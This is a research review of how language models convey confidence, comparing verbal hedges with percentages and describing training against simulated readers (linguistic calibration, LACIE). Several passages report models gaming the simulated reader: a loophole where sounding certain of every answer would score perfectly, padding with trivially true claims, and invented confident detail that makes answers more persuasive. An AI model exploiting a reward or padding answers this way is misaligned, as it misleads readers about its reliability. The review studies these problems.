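With a more accurate AI, hedges placed at random would lower people's accuracy. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right roughly 70% of the time. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions, which cancel out at about 57%. The estimates are rough, but most current chatbots are right more often than that on everyday questions, so their hedges help only if they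 are more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested informative hedges, using a game in which looking up the answer was always an option. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. More generally, if a right answer is worth $G$ and a wrong one costs $L$, someone with probability $p$ of getting a right answer should rely on it when

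$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the game this threshold is 50%. Emphatic phrases always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, and 25 people made the correct choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds. Two kinds of phrase were enough because the accuracy of the answers that came with them, 100% for emphatic phrases and 0% for hedges, was far from the threshold.

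Percentages should help more when the threshold for acting falls between two phrases. Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so the reader should rely on an answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If a model that is 92% sure writes "very likely" and the reader takes this to mean 70%, the reader will waste time checking the answer. Writing "92%" would avoid that. None of these language-model experiments included such a case.

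Overconfidence hurt people's choices in the game even after it stopped. For another group of 25, five emphatic answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the next 30, when the phrases were accurate again. A third group saw five needless hedges instead, and recovered from 66% to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants. They say earlier work with numerical confidence also found lasting harm from overconfidence, so percentages don't seem to prevent it.

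Some evidence suggests that numbers can improve decisions. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing an AI system's numerical confidence helped people classify sentiment and answer questions better. Dhami and Mandel describe a study of national security officials in which precise numbers, compared with words, made the officials keener to gather more information but didn't make their decisions riskier or more overconfident. Neither result shows that people decide better when a chatbot gives a percentage than when it hedges in words.

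Where the confidence appears may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for each token, for each relation between things in the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Showing it for each token made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for each relation made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead, so a display meant to prompt checking can end up replacing it.

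### Showing both

A model could write "likely, about 70%", so that the sentence reads naturally and the number makes the meaning precise. This improves on the word alone. Mandel and Irwin's experiment supported showing a number, and Dhami and Mandel report that putting the IPCC's ranges in brackets after its phrases raised agreement with the official meanings from 28% to 54% in one study. Almost half of the readings in that study still fell outside the range printed next to the phrase, because many people stick to their own sense of a word.

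"Likely, about 70%" may not improve on "about 70%". Dhami and Mandel describe a study of cancer treatments in which patients who saw a word such as "common" with a precise figure expected more side effects than those who saw only the figure, and were no more satisfied with the information. After a forecast turned out wrong, people also thought less of the forecaster if the word had come first ("unlikely, 20%") than if the number had. That would favour "about 70%, so it's likely" over the more natural "likely, about 70%".

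van der Bles and colleagues tested combined formats for statistics, with mixed results. "An estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the figure, whereas a plain range after the estimate did not. In an experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure more uncertain than those who saw just 3.9%, but trusted it as much. "Estimated" on its own made no significant difference, and the fact-checking organisation Full Fact also warns that such words aren't enough to get uncertainty across.

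A number can imply more precision than the model has. A model that writes "73%" may be unable to distinguish 73% from 65%, and few readers will know this. Rounding to the nearest 10% helps and barely affects the Brier score. Writing "about 70%" also shows readers that the number is rounded.

A range such as "60–80%" shows uncertainty more openly but has its own problems. According to Dhami and Mandel, some people take the top or bottom of a range as the most likely value, and others put off a decision in the hope of learning more, even when waiting is harmful. A range can also lead readers to confuse the chance that the answer is right with the model's uncertainty about that chance. For a single decision, a reader usually needs only the middle of the range.

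In their review, Dhami and Mandel find that people with weaker number skills also do worse with words. They distinguish less well between phrases, and their interpretations depend more on the subject. In one study cited in the review, precise numbers didn't harm the performance of people with very low numeracy scores. These findings count against the usual argument for using words, which is that some people have low numeracy. Full Fact notes that numbers can be hard to grasp and make some people switch off. Dhami and Mandel favour numbers for important decisions but accept that words may be ideal for everyday conversation. Mandel helped to run several of the experiments they reviewed.

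A model that states its confidence in both a word and a number can also contradict itself, as in "likely, about 40%". A developer can prevent this by having the model state only the number and using a program to add the matching word from a fixed table.

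## Models trained against a simulated reader

Developers can let the model choose between words and numbers during training. The model phrases its answer freely, a reader draws a conclusion from it, and the model is rewarded when that conclusion is accurate. People would be too slow to read the many thousands of answers this takes, so another language model plays the reader. Researchers built two systems of this kind in 2024. In one, the simulated reader forecasts the answer to a question, and in the other it accepts or rejects what the model wrote.

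### Calibration defined by a reader's forecasts

A paragraph about a painter might make ten claims, of which seven are true. It has no single confidence to compare with a single outcome, so the usual definition of calibration doesn't apply. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore apply the definition to the reader. Someone reads a paragraph $z$, later faces a related question $x$, and divides their probability among the possible answers. If $f(x,z)$ is that forecast, the model is linguistically calibrated for this reader when

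$$\Pr(\text{top answer is right} \mid f \text{ gives it probability } \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta.$$

A paragraph can be calibrated for a reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% but badly calibrated for one who takes it to mean 85%.

A doctor whose forecasts for several diagnoses are all calibrated can correctly estimate the expected loss from each treatment. The condition above guarantees less, because it covers only the diagnosis the doctor thinks most likely.

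Training uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. If $y$ is the true answer, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave it:

$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y.$$

The questions come from TriviaQA. Claude 2 turned each one into a request for a paragraph, such as one about the famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on board a ship. (The answer is *Treasure Island*.)

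Training has two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests, and Claude 2 merges each set into one paragraph that states confidence in each claim according to how often it appears. If six of the eight name *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph might give that answer a 75% chance of being correct. Supervised fine-tuning then trains Llama on the merged paragraphs.

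The second stage is reinforcement learning. Calling Claude at every step would cost too much, so two smaller models learn to imitate its forecasts. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers, and the other gives each a probability. Because the second model judges each answer separately, its probabilities needn't add up to 100%. That leaves a loophole, since a paragraph that made every candidate sound certain would get a perfect score. Band and colleagues close it with a penalty:

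$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|1 - \sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|.$$

They prove that the reward stays proper for any $\lambda$ above 1, and they used 5. With that value, doubling probabilities that add up to 1 would add $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the reward and subtract 5. Another penalty keeps the model's writing close to what it learned in the first stage, which gives it less room to exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

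This reward encourages a model to name alternatives. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the trained model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. The silencer is right, so if the reader accepts those figures, the reward is $\ln 0.25$, or −1.39. A comparison model, trained only to be accurate, wrote that he invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believed it would give the silencer no probability. The researchers set a floor of 0.0001 on the probability, so the reward would be −9.21. Adding "I'm not sure, but" would have warned the reader without mentioning the silencer.

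### A hedge and a percentage with the same reward

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right that a country's capital is city A, and the only alternative is city B. It could write "There is a 70% chance that it's A; otherwise it's B" or "It's likely A; otherwise it's B". If the reader takes "likely" to mean 70%, both sentences lead to the same forecast. The reward is $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$ when A is right and $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$ when B is, so the expected reward for either sentence is

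$$0.7 \times (-0.36) + 0.3 \times (-1.20) = -0.61.$$

Training then favors neither format. But if the reader takes "likely" to mean 85%, the expected reward for using the word falls to −0.68, and the model should learn to use a word that conveys less confidence, or a percentage.

Disagreement among readers also lowers the expected reward for a hedge. If half of them take "likely" as 60% and half as 80%, the average reading of 70% is right, but the expected reward is −0.64. Percentages therefore have a small advantage when readers interpret words differently, provided the simulated reader's interpretations vary too.

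The trained model expresses confidence in both percentages and words. Its paragraph about the barrel of apples gives a 75% chance to *Treasure Island* and 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, then uses the word "confident" for the claim that the story involves buried treasure. According to Band and colleagues, the claim that answers the question usually has a number. Verbal hedges tend to go with surrounding details, which get little direct feedback because the reward covers one question per paragraph.

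The trained model's use of percentages isn't good evidence that models favor them by default, because Claude's merged paragraphs already contained both percentages and words, and the second stage discouraged large changes. The trained model also pads its paragraphs with claims that are almost certainly true. In a paragraph on elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, it gave "metalloids" a 70% chance of being the right term and ended by saying it was sure that a term for them exists.

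### Results with Claude and with people

The "accuracy only" columns are for the comparison model, which doesn't state its confidence.

| Test and reader | Accuracy: accuracy only | Accuracy: first stage | Accuracy: both stages | ECE: accuracy only | ECE: first stage | ECE: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude | 63.3% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, people | 59.6% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
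| SciQ, Claude | 56.1% | 54.9% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ, Claude | 38.0% | 38.5% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, Claude | 39.9% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

The comparison model's ECE is high largely because its plain statements count as 100% confident, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. The gain from the first stage to the second is more informative, since both versions state their confidence. On TriviaQA, the simulated reader's feedback cut ECE by about a third and raised accuracy by nearly four points. The final model's single paragraph was about as well calibrated as a paragraph that Claude merged from eight fresh drafts (0.108 against 0.112).

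Most of the improvement carried over to science questions, but much less of it carried over to the biomedical questions in BioASQ. The ECE there was 0.342, which means that readers' confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 34 percentage points on average.

The biographies are a better test of hedges because more of their claims include words that express confidence. Claude converted those words to numbers with the help of a phrase table from an older human study, which puts "likely" at 75% and "possible" at 30%. Part of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims that were easier to get right. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* deliberately trades specificity for accuracy in the same way.

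Crowdworkers read paragraphs about 1,008 questions, gave the probability expressed in each paragraph for its leading answer, and marked whether that answer was right. ECE based on their readings was almost the same as ECE based on Claude's, but readers can disagree about many paragraphs and still produce similar averages. On individual paragraphs from the final model, the crowdworkers' readings correlated with Claude's at only 0.626, whereas two crowdworkers' readings correlated with each other at 0.886 on a small sample.

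The true agreement may be lower. Band and colleagues removed five of their 15 annotators after their agreement with Claude dropped, which would have excluded people who read the paragraphs differently as well as careless ones. The annotators also saw the correct answer, so the test measured how they read the text, not whether it helped them make decisions. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements are unambiguous percentages, and suggest studying how closely models and people agree on vaguer wording.

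### LACIE: a listener that accepts or rejects

An answer can sound confident without containing a hedge or a number. If a model says it remembers seeing a film on the big screen, the invented memory makes its answer more convincing. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, train models to control such cues along with explicit statements of confidence. Their method has five steps:

1. A speaker model, Mistral 7B, writes ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions.
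2. A program checks whether each answer is right and blanks out the answer itself, leaving the wording around it.
3. A listener model, also Mistral 7B, reads the rest. Its instructions are to pretend to know nothing about the world and accept the answer if it sounds confident. A probability of acceptance above 0.66, the median, counts as acceptance.
4. The researchers pair up answers to the same question and rank them. A right answer that the listener accepts ties with a wrong one that it rejects. A right answer that it rejects comes next, and a wrong one that it accepts comes last.
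5. The speaker trains on 13,785 of these pairs by DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable.

To see what the ranking encourages, give the two best outcomes 1 point, the worst 0, and a rejected right answer $b$ points, where $b$ is between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, sounding confident earns $p$ on average and sounding doubtful earns $(1-p) + bp$. Confidence pays when

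$$p > \frac{1}{2-b},$$

which is always above 50%. The ranking doesn't fix $b$, so the exact threshold is unclear. Nor does it reward finer distinctions, because an answer that is 70% likely to be right and one that is 99% likely can both aim for acceptance. "It's likely A" and "A, 70%" earn the same if the listener accepts both, and so does "It's definitely A". Band and colleagues' reward would distinguish the last from the other two.

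With the listener's probability as the confidence, LACIE raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B, from 0.57 to 0.72 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. Training the same models only to prefer right answers gave 0.58, 0.63 and 0.65, so much of the gain seems to come from the listener. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, however, the listener made little difference, as training only to prefer right answers reached 0.71 and LACIE 0.72.

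The trained models also began to decline questions, although no training example did so. Mistral declined 25% of them, up from 1%. Before training, it had been right on 33% of the questions it later declined and 62% of the rest, so it mostly declined questions it had been getting wrong. Still, its accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues exclude refusals from ECE but don't say whether they also exclude them from AUROC, so refusals may account for part of the gain in AUROC.

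Five people then judged the answers that Mistral gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The table leaves out questions whose answers they already knew.

| Answers from | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Mistral with LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

People accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% after, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The human AUROC, calculated by treating acceptance and rejection as two confidence levels, rose from 0.54 to 0.70. Both values are close to the listener's. This is the most direct evidence that training against a simulated reader can help real readers, though it comes from five annotators and one small model, tested on the kind of question used in training.

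The scoring rules in the human test favoured caution. Accepting a wrong answer cost a point and rejecting a right one cost half a point, which corresponds to a $b$ of 0.25 and a threshold of 57% for accepting an answer. But the instructions told people to reject answers that were less than 50% likely to be right. Both sets of answers came with the same rules, so the rules can't explain the difference between them.

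LACIE also changed the model's tone and made its answers more detailed. When asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the model gave the right answer, stated 100% confidence and added "Duh." The reward favours anything that gets a right answer accepted, including invented detail. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting wrong answers, so a model that learned to rely on detail could mislead people whenever it misjudged its own accuracy.

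### Do models read hedges as people do?

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 Americans and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Nobody could answer by checking the facts. The sentences used 14 uncertainty phrases, such as "likely", and answers were multiples of 5%.

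| Reader | Chance of matching a random person's answer | Average gap from the human mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives people's commonest answer | 27.6% | – |
| Individual person | 17.6% | 8.9 points |
| Gemini | 25.4% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.6 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 5.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8% | 12.0 points |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1% | 21.4 points |

Seven of the ten models agreed with people better than individual people agreed with one another, so the larger models are good guides to the typical meaning of a phrase. Small models are riskier. LACIE used a small model as its listener, with 7 billion parameters, but that model only had to accept or reject answers.

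A simulated reader can match the typical interpretation of a phrase without reproducing the range of interpretations in a population. The first column rewards a reader for always giving the most common answer, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. GPT-4's answers varied little even with random sampling. Studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that people have used or interpreted "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. If a simulated reader gives the word one fixed value, training doesn't penalize the model for that disagreement, and hedges look as precise as percentages.

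The models' own knowledge also biases how they interpret uncertainty phrases. When Belem and colleagues switched to statements that were plainly true or false, the six best models gave the same phrase a value 7 points lower on average if the statement was false. People's readings shifted much less. The models' gap varied widely by phrase and was as large as 49.5 points for "possible".

In training, a simulated reader that has its own information about the answers can reward the model for confidence signals that aren't in its text. Suppose the model writes "possible" on every answer, and the reader interprets it as 55% when the answer is right and 35% when it is wrong. The reader's forecasts have an AUROC of 1. The model's wording has an AUROC of 0.5, so it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know the answers judge which ones are right.

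Blanking out the answer, as LACIE does, removes much of this problem. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues added the step because telling the listener to ignore its knowledge didn't work well, and the listener accepted most of the answers it had written itself. Band and colleagues relied on instructions. Their model often gave percentages, which probably reduced the problem, since "30%" leaves less room for interpretation than "possible".

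### Newer tests and possible repairs

A model that interprets hedges as people do may still use them differently in its own writing. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled the values people assign to 115 phrases and used them to score hedges written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where AUROC was below 0.5.

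Their remedy, VOCAL, fits new values to the model's accuracy and pulls similar phrases towards similar values, so that the values for rare phrases don't depend on a handful of answers. The refitted table would be a poor reader to train against because it would reward the model for continuing to use phrases in its own way.

Evaluators can also push a simulated reader towards human readings through its instructions. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tells its judge that "likely" is more assertive than "probable" and that "chances are slight" is more assertive than "highly unlikely". Part of the check on this judge used phrases from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, which includes those four, so the check partly tests whether the judge can follow instructions. The paper also tells the judge to give the maximum score when an answer avoids the question. That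 may suit the paper's metric, but few people would read an evasive reply as confident.

Training the reader on human data looks more promising. Tao and colleagues' mapper, which learned from crowdworkers' ratings, had about half of GPT-5's error in judging how confident a sentence sounds. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that a model trained to act as a chatbot user produced more varied conversations than GPT-4o prompted to do the same, and that assistants struggled more when talking to it. A prompted reader may similarly be too uniform and too easy to satisfy.

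A trainer could also use several simulated readers, as Yeh and colleagues do when rewriting finished answers, and draw a different one for each answer during reinforcement learning. Ideally, the final test would use people whose ratings were not used to build those readers.

A simulated reader may interpret confidence statements as people do but still act on them differently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that language models appear to overestimate how rational people are. A simulated reader that sees "30%" will forecast 30%, while Warren and colleagues' participants rated low-confidence answers almost as accurate as high-confidence ones. Optimising the simulated reader's forecasts can make a model's wording honest for readers who take it into account, but a reward based on what people do with an answer would need data on their choices as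 well as their interpretations.
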